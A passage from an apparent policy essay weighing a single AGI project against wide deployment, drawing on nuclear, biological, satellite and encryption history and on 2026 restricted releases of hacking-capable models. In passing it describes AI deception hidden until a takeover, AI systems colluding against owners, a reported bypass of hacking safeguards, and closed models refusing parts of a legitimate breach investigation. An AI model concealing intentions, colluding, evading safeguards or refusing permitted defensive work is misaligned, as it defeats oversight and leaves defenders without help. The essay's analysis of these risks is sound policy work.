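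The attack cost about $1,000 in computing. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October and took 12 to 48 hours to develop.

If the patch gap is *G* and building the attack takes *T*, users are exposed for *G* − *T*, or not at all if *T* is longer. If *G* is seven days, an expert who needs three weeks to build the attack is too late, but a model that needs two days leaves users exposed for five. Mozilla can't slow the model down, but if it sent out repairs in less than 12 hours, users could install them before even the fastest of these attacks was ready.

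After the researchers reported the unpublished flaw, Mozilla closed it on 27 October for everyone who installed the update. A good defence can also make attacks much more expensive. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome browser in a similar way and failed, although a better model might succeed. Keeping the code private may not be enough to prevent attacks. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic reports that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview built 8 complete attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish.

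Building an attack is only one stage of a successful crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal using the Firefox attack would still have to get victims to visit the web page. Some flaws also require a different attack for each target. The security company Hacktron found that, for a serious flaw in the programming language PHP, the best closed models could adapt an attack to a new target within hours, while the open-weight models it tested could not (*PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, 2026). Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

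Defensive acceleration works if defenders get the tools at least as early as attackers and can deliver repairs before attackers exploit the flaws. This supports giving hospitals and software makers good tools for finding and repairing flaws, but it doesn't always require publishing a model's weights, because a developer could give selected defenders access first. The developer might choose too few defenders, however, or its safeguards might get in their way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, advanced closed models refused to help with parts of the company's investigation, so the company used open-weight models.

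Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web calls this overstated (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Delangue's claim is reasonable when the attacks exploit the same flaw and people install the fix, but much less so when each attack needs a different defence.

Buterin doesn't think better defences are enough. Bitcoinist, another cryptocurrency site, reports that he also wants strong liability rules and other regulatory safeguards. If stronger action became necessary, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. In February 2026 he restated his opposition to "indiscriminate acceleration", according to OneKey's *Vitalik Revisited Ethereum × AI* (2026). His programme is therefore compatible with a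 temporary halt to frontier training, but not with leaving one organisation permanently in charge.

### Learning from small failures

Technologies often fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, so if many people use AI while it is still weak, they can discover its faults before it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen inside organisations, because an AI system will have to do well at unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, if someone told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

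In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to misuse in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Alexander, who is neutral about open-weight models, observes that the public dislikes preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after a small one. He argues that AI will make terrorists with biological weapons twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough for governments to ban dangerous models.

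Alexander also gives the main objection, which is that such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning. Suppose terrorists attempt one attack every two years on average. Going from twice as effective to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, this would take three years, and the chance of at least one attempt in that time would be 78 per cent. If it doubled every month, this would take nine months, and the chance would be 31 per cent. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking would alarm people in any case.

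If people had already downloaded a model, even a quick ban would leave their copies in circulation. Learning from failure is therefore safer when people rent access to a model than when they download it.

A deceptive AI might give no warning. Alexander argues that a superintelligence planning to take control would avoid alarming people until it was ready, so waiting for a small disaster would be foolish. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since researchers can examine a model's internal workings and put safeguards outside it. They are right that the warning need not be a disaster, because researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. But gradual release can protect people from loss of control only if researchers can recognise such behaviour while the systems are still weak and developers respond to it.

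### Making use of delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests preparing for a known danger before it spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability in the most advanced models and ends when that capability becomes widely available.

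Toner agrees that a few terrorists with sufficiently advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but she doubts that anyone could keep such AI from them indefinitely. Governments can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres. But to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid, they have to control every system above a fixed level of ability, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil.

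Better forecasts and tests start the buffer earlier, and delaying the release of weights makes it end later. If tests gave two months' warning of a capability and open-weight models matched it six months after it appeared, defenders would have eight months. In that time they could train the staff who run essential services, put the best AI into defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment. But if replacing the software in a power grid took three years, eight months would be far too short.

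The buffer for cyberattacks is shrinking: the UK AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the capability lag fell from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven. Developers can voluntarily add some time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said in August 2026 it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at hacking. The Firefox attack still worked on a release from late October, more than ten weeks after that warning. Announcing a danger does little unless the people who maintain vulnerable systems change how they work.

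Toner's proposal lies between a single project and immediate open release. She approves of keeping new models private for months or years and publishing equivalents later. A single project with a long lead could give outsiders even more time to prepare, but only if it told them what was coming and let them use its AI for defence. If the project were secret, they might get no warning and start preparing only after the capability leaked.

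She thinks society might not adapt in time if several new dangers arrived within a few years, or if somebody found a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doesn't apply her argument to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Adaptation buffers reduce misuse if people act on the warning and can finish their defences before the capability spreads.

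### Many holders as a check on one another

Wide deployment could also protect people from abuse by whoever controls AI, which is the main worry about concentrating power in a single project. If many companies, governments and citizens have capable systems, they can use them to detect and resist each other's abuses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

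These checks work only if the holders have comparable power. A million people with last year's model may not be able to restrain a company that has this year's model and far more chips. The holders must also have different interests and keep control of their own systems, because AI systems that cooperated against their owners would not provide these checks.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues examine such problems in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They describe three ways in which groups of AI systems can cause harm, even if each system works properly by itself:

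- **Miscoordination.** Systems with the same goal fail to act together, as when two self-driving cars each expect the other to give way.
- **Conflict.** Systems with different goals harm one another or third parties, as rival military systems might.
- **Collusion.** Systems cooperate when they should compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high without instructions to do so.

Collusion is the most direct threat to mutual checks. Conflict is also dangerous, because machines may respond to one another too quickly for people to intervene. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. The market recovered the same day, partly because an exchange briefly stopped trading in one important contract. Such a pause requires authority over all the traders, so even a system with many independent AI holders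 needs some central rules.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

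Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence without a plot or a rebellious AI. For example, an insurance company might first use AI to advise its managers on claims. When a competitor lets AI settle claims immediately, the company has to do the same or lose customers. Its managers eventually understand too little about the decisions to overrule them, and the company replaces the managers too. As wages fall, the government raises more of its money from AI companies and has less reason to listen to workers. Each choice makes sense for the organisation that makes it, and any organisation that refused would lose to the others.

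People would still have votes and property at the start, and they could use AI to defend both. According to Erdscribe's summary, Buterin said in February 2026 that language models could overcome the limits of human attention and make more demanding forms of voting and collective decision-making practical. That would help if people could tell whether their AI advisers served their interests. Otherwise they would depend on AI for political judgement as well as work.

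Gradual disempowerment is a strong objection to relying on competition to keep people in control, but it doesn't automatically favour a single project. If one developer sold access to everybody, insurers would still face competitive pressure to replace their managers with its AI. If it served only the government, officials could become less dependent on clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. Under either arrangement, a law could reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to reject a large insurance claim. It could apply to every competitor so that careful companies didn't lose business. It would work only if those people still understood the decisions well enough to disagree with the AI.

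## Historical precedents for concentrated and dispersed technology

The arguments for and against a single project depend on how governments, scientists and companies would behave, and earlier technologies give some evidence of this. Five cases test different claims: that a single secret project would be careful, that rivals would accept one international owner, that a centralised programme would learn from its accidents, that one country could lead a monopoly that others joined willingly, and that a government could hold back cheap software.

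### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, roughly $35 billion in today's money, and at its peak it employed about 130,000 people. More than 90% of the money went on factories and the uranium and plutonium they produced.

From early on, the project's scientists took seriously the danger that a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each fusion would release more heat. The fire would spread if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery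 of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon calculated that such a fire was extremely unlikely.

Three of the project's scientists set out the full argument in a 1946 report. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous one. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material burning with perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The scientists still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

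This was good safety work, and it shows that people in a race can stop to check for a catastrophe. But the scientists wrote the full report a year after the first test, and nobody outside the project could check the earlier calculations or help decide how small the risk had to be. American bomb designers later made a serious mistake in a different calculation. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the force was 15 million tonnes because they had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

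The project was less careful in its own laboratories. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core, to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction, when he dropped a brick onto it. He died of radiation sickness 25 days later. Nine months after the accident, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell slightly open around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The Los Alamos laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand only after Slotin's accident. Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so wartime pressure can't fully explain them.

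Many of the scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for this reason, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but Japan's own bomb programme had made little progress. The lack of a close competitor did not slow the Americans down, whereas in the race models a team with no competitors takes full precautions.

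Secrecy failed to keep the project's information from the Soviet Union, the most important future rival. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed information to the Soviets. The American government also released some itself in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the project had made the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, supported publication, partly to justify the cost and partly to show staff what they could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves later cut a reference to an unexpected problem in the reactors, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

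The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The test surprised most military planners. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a lead helps safety only if the country ahead knows how large its lead is, and the United States did not.

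The United States used those years to build more bombs, going from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, rather than to make the technology safer for the world. Several generals and well-known writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the government decided against this partly because the public was tired of war and the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe. They add that overconfidence in the American lead may also have restrained people who favoured an attack, and that reliable news of Soviet progress could have started a war. This suggests that the intelligence a cautious leader needs about a rival can also tempt an aggressive leader to attack.

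Some people reject the comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI. A commentary in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, calls the two polar opposites because the American government started the bomb project, controlled it throughout and understood the science. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that private companies do most AI development and that knowledge of AI is already international. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI would therefore have to take over or merge existing companies, and much of the knowledge would be outside their monopoly from the start. These differences make such a project harder to create and would probably shorten its lead, but they would not make its staff or leaders more careful than those of the 1940s.

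### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic monopoly to an international body. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the country on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the other members that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch had adapted a plan by a group of advisers that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos. The advisers doubted that inspectors could stop countries from secretly turning civilian nuclear plants into bomb factories, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous facility itself. It would spread these facilities among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have all of them. Los Alamos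 National Laboratory notes that the advisers' version relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

Baruch added penalties for violations and left more of the mining to private companies. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
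| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of the process | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous facilities | An international authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country applies its own laws |
| Veto in the Security Council | Does not apply to atomic matters | Still applies |

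Each plan asked the other side to take the greater risk first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, remarked that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. The Baruch Plan would have made it disclose this information while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw.

The Soviet government had other reasons to refuse. A survey of its facilities would have revealed targets for American bombers, and foreign inspectors might have weakened Stalin's control of the country. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so a Soviet adviser expected the United States to control the new authority in practice. Stalin had also committed to building his own bomb, and historians doubt he would have accepted any form of international control. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted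 for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and other countries understood the abstentions as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think a better negotiator would probably have failed too, because inspection conflicted with security. An agreement is possible only if a country can give inspectors enough access to be sure it has no secret programme without endangering itself. In 1946 the United States needed to see almost everything, and the Soviet Union regarded almost any access as a threat. The case therefore supports research on ways to reduce the access inspectors need, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed laboratory for checking compliance with AI agreements.

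The plan may not have been a fair test of whether rivals will accept one owner. The introduction to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the plan an early and serious attempt to control atomic weapons. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope in international control and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. A sincere offer with a fairer sequence of steps might have had a better chance, though probably not with Stalin.

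Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the episode to AI and suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later events give this some support. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority Baruch had proposed, and most countries later joined a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now.

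Partial measures might work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs rare material and a nuclear test is easy to detect. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. Both differences would make an AI agreement harder. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers understood one another better than in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed.

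### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19, a military site in the city, of making biological weapons in breach of a 1972 treaty. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that people from the Soviet programme later confirmed this. Maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax factory.

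Independent scientists needed 15 years to establish where the anthrax came from. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied instead on interviews with families, pathologists' notes, gravestones and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. The researchers mapped 66 patients and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, two days before the first recorded case.

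Secrecy probably increased the death toll. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not even tell local health authorities what had happened. Doctors confirmed anthrax by laboratory test on 11 April, nine days after the leak. Meselson and colleagues' table of cases lists at least 14 deaths before that day and 48 on or after it. Some people fell ill only in May, so officials who knew about the leak could have given antibiotics to everyone in the strip while most of the victims were still well. Clinics vaccinated tens of thousands of residents from mid-April, but posters warned people about uninspected meat and police shot stray dogs.

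The official story also misled outside experts. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, heard the Soviet doctors' account in 1988 and called it completely plausible. He changed his mind after he could visit the city and see the evidence. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, when he was president of Russia.

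Yeltsin recalled that the defence minister had received a request to scrap the factory, but that the laboratories moved to another region and continued their work. Wampler and Blanton describe a new plant in Kazakhstan that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal. Its staff may have maintained their filters better, but nobody outside could check. The accident should have raised doubts about the whole programme, but it led to a larger programme instead.

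A legal AI project would have less to hide than a programme that broke a treaty, and it could report accidents to inspectors with security clearance. But if it feared foreign rivals, it would still have a strong reason to conceal a failure that revealed what its system could do. Outsiders might also find less evidence than the graves and dead sheep that anthrax left downwind, because the only record of an AI's misbehaviour might be on the project's own computers.

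### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model for an international AGI project, is a rare example of a shared monopoly that other countries joined willingly. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 under temporary agreements. Members invested money and paid for the service, and in return received profits, technical information and a chance to win contracts.

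Votes depended on use of the system, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. The founders limited this power by requiring extra votes for important decisions.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who could supply them in 1964 |
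|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority | The United States alone |
| Fourteen important matters | The United States plus 12.5 per cent | The United States and at least some Europeans |
| Some of these, including budgets and launches, after 60 days without agreement | The United States plus 8.5 per cent | The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia |

No Intelsat decision could pass without the United States, but the United States could not decide the most important questions alone. The Europeans could delay some decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The arrangement also worked quickly. The founding agreements came two years after the American law that started the process, and Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by 1969.

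Europe accepted these terms largely because it had no better option. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that their technology was not good enough. They also obtained a promise to renegotiate later, by which time everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from the American company that had run the system, and created a procedure for approving separate satellite networks.

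Intelsat's monopoly ended gradually. National satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems followed in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s. Rich countries no longer needed Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed the American government's political reason for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that allies will join a monopoly led by one country if that country is far ahead and offers them technology, income and some influence, but not that rivals will. The Soviet Union stayed out and started its own, much smaller system in 1971. Armed forces also kept separate satellites, so no member had to entrust its most sensitive communications to the shared system. AGI would be far more important to the military, and Forethought suggests that full membership of an AGI project might have to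 be limited to a few close allies.

Today's allies also have more to bargain with, because the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its advanced chips. This might make American leaders more willing to share control, but the negotiations could take longer. The project proposed in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would still give the United States 52 per cent of the votes.

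The end of Intelsat's monopoly did little harm, since competition mainly made telephone calls cheaper. But a new competitor to an AGI monopoly might restart the race the monopoly was meant to prevent. Governments that copied Intelsat would therefore need to decide what should happen after ten or fifteen years, when members wanted their own systems.

### Encryption software

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only people with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Intelligence agencies feared that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their communications.

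In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover print. Volunteers abroad later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

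The rules had more effect on companies. The government let them export weak encryption with 40-bit keys, which have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Netscape's American web browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days by trying keys on computers at several research institutions. Most foreign users still had the weaker browser for years because it was the one Netscape could legally offer them.

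The US government tried to spread encryption while keeping a way to read the messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the agencies access, and few people bought the chip. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the government's restrictions on exporting encryption violated the free speech rights of a mathematician who wanted to publish his code, though it later withdrew the decision. The government removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

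The controls therefore delayed strong encryption for ordinary customers by several years but hardly affected anyone determined to get it. A government that wants to prevent misuse by a few dangerous people needs the opposite result. The controls also left a lasting weakness, because many websites still accepted the old export keys in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

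Published AI weights are as hard to recall as Zimmermann's encryption program. But one skilled person could write encryption software from published mathematics and run it on a home computer, whereas a frontier model needs chips that governments can count and control. The encryption case is therefore stronger evidence against trying to contain a model after its release than against controls on training. The stakes were also lower. Strong encryption mostly protects people, and online shopping and banking came to depend on it, so the government benefited from failing to restrict it.

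### Three yardsticks, five cases

The two secret weapons programmes give little support to the idea that a monopoly or a large lead makes people careful. The Manhattan Project's scientists studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but their leaders did not slow down when the German threat disappeared. The Soviet programme grew after its anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk. Independent researchers found the faults in Clipper and in Netscape's export encryption, and established the source of the anthrax once they could reach Sverdlovsk. These cases support letting outsiders examine a system, which a single project could allow without giving its technology to everybody.

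The cases are less informative about the spread of risk. The bomb's secrets leaked even though the project was concentrated, and one missing filter at an anthrax factory endangered a whole city. But several factories would have had more chances to make the same mistake. Encryption was the only one of the five technologies that spread to ordinary people, and it can't kill anyone, so the cases offer no direct evidence about the greatest danger of wide deployment, that a few of many users would cause a catastrophe.

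The cases differ most clearly in political feasibility. Allies joined Intelsat when the United States was far ahead and the technology was mainly commercial. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have exposed its defences to a rival that already had the bomb. The United States would probably find it easier to recruit Britain or Japan than China to an AGI project it led. Even a successful monopoly might be brief, since the United States was the only country with atomic weapons for just four years and Intelsat kept its near-monopoly for little more than a decade.

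These five cases don't show how often single projects are careless or monopolies collapse. Even if five cases were picked at random and all turned out the same way, the true rate could be as low as 48 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. These five are not a random sample, because they are all famous, all involve the American or Soviet government, and most became famous because something went wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the outcome in 1946 is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They recommend focusing more on how people made their decisions, such as why Groves misjudged the Soviet Union, than on counting who succeeded.

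## Evidence from models kept under their developers' control

The five historical cases involved technologies very unlike AI, but the behaviour of AI developers now provides evidence too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that they considered too dangerous to release in full to everyone. Both companies kept the weights on their own servers and chose who could use the most dangerous functions. Neither company was the only AI project, since they competed with each other and with several other companies, but each alone controlled a very capable system.

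### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and building attacks that exploit them. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations responsible for widely used software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

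In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was withholding the model because no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

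Restricted release depended on vetting users, because the price alone would not have kept criminals away. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed the model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a long simulated attack. At the output price, an attempt would have cost at most $12,500, which many criminal groups could afford.

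Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical) in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have publicly readable code and often rely on volunteers. The table shows what had happened to the serious flaws in those projects by 22 May.

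| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The maintainers had repaired only 14 per cent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and puts the share repaired at about 6 per cent (97 of 1,596). These figures are early, since software makers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. But the maintainers were also overworked, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

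Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model sold to business customers, did better by this measure. Customers used it to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could repair so many mostly because they were working on their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough, because many of those flaws may have been minor and the count of 75 repairs excludes what Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. Still, it suggests that defenders gain more from using a good model on their own software than from getting reports from a better model they can't use.

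It is also unclear how much of Glasswing's success came from the model itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Most of the more impressive figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who want the programme to look successful.

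### How long the lead lasted

AISI's simulated attack on a company's network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

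On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview, was already generally available. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* confirmed in May that GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By this measure, restricted release gave defenders about three weeks.

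The real lead was probably longer. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no other model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing's partners had the stronger one.

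Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to build attacks rather than find flaws. It estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This suggests that the stronger version led GPT-5.5 by roughly four months, though the intervals overlap. A four-month lead would cover the usual 90 days for repairing a flaw, but a lead of three weeks would end before most repairs were finished.

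Anthropic could restrict only its own model, and OpenAI reached a different judgement about GPT-5.5 and put it on sale, so much of the capability became available anyway. A single national project would have prevented this, unless a foreign developer had released a similar model. This is the strongest evidence for a single project in the 2026 record. However, Epoch AI notes that sceptics of Anthropic's caution point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. Either the danger at that level of capability was smaller than Anthropic feared, or OpenAI's safeguards and ordinary defences were good enough.

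Anthropic itself soon moved towards wider access. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a general release. Before the end of the month it was distributing Claude Fable 5, a model with Mythos-level abilities and safeguards that limit its use in risky areas. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in between, but someone soon reported a way around the hacking safeguards. The Trump administration then used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

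That episode shows one advantage of developers keeping the weights, which is that a government that discovers a fault in a model can have the developer switch it off. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders, who had done nothing wrong. Organisations that depend on a single supplier for their defences need a substitute in case the supplier or its government withdraws the service.

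When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it withheld mainly the dangerous functions, whereas Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview, including its abilities in fields where it posed little danger. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger and said that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Other customers could use the model for ordinary work, but it would refuse advanced cyber requests.

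By late November Anthropic had a similar arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that intervene in risky tasks. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview in April.

This arrangement lets many more people benefit from a powerful model, but it relies much more on the safeguards. An attacker who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to deceive Anthropic's vetting staff or break into a partner's account. With Fable or Astra, an attacker can become a customer and look for a way around the restrictions, and a method that works for one customer may work for all of them until the developer blocks it.

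### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

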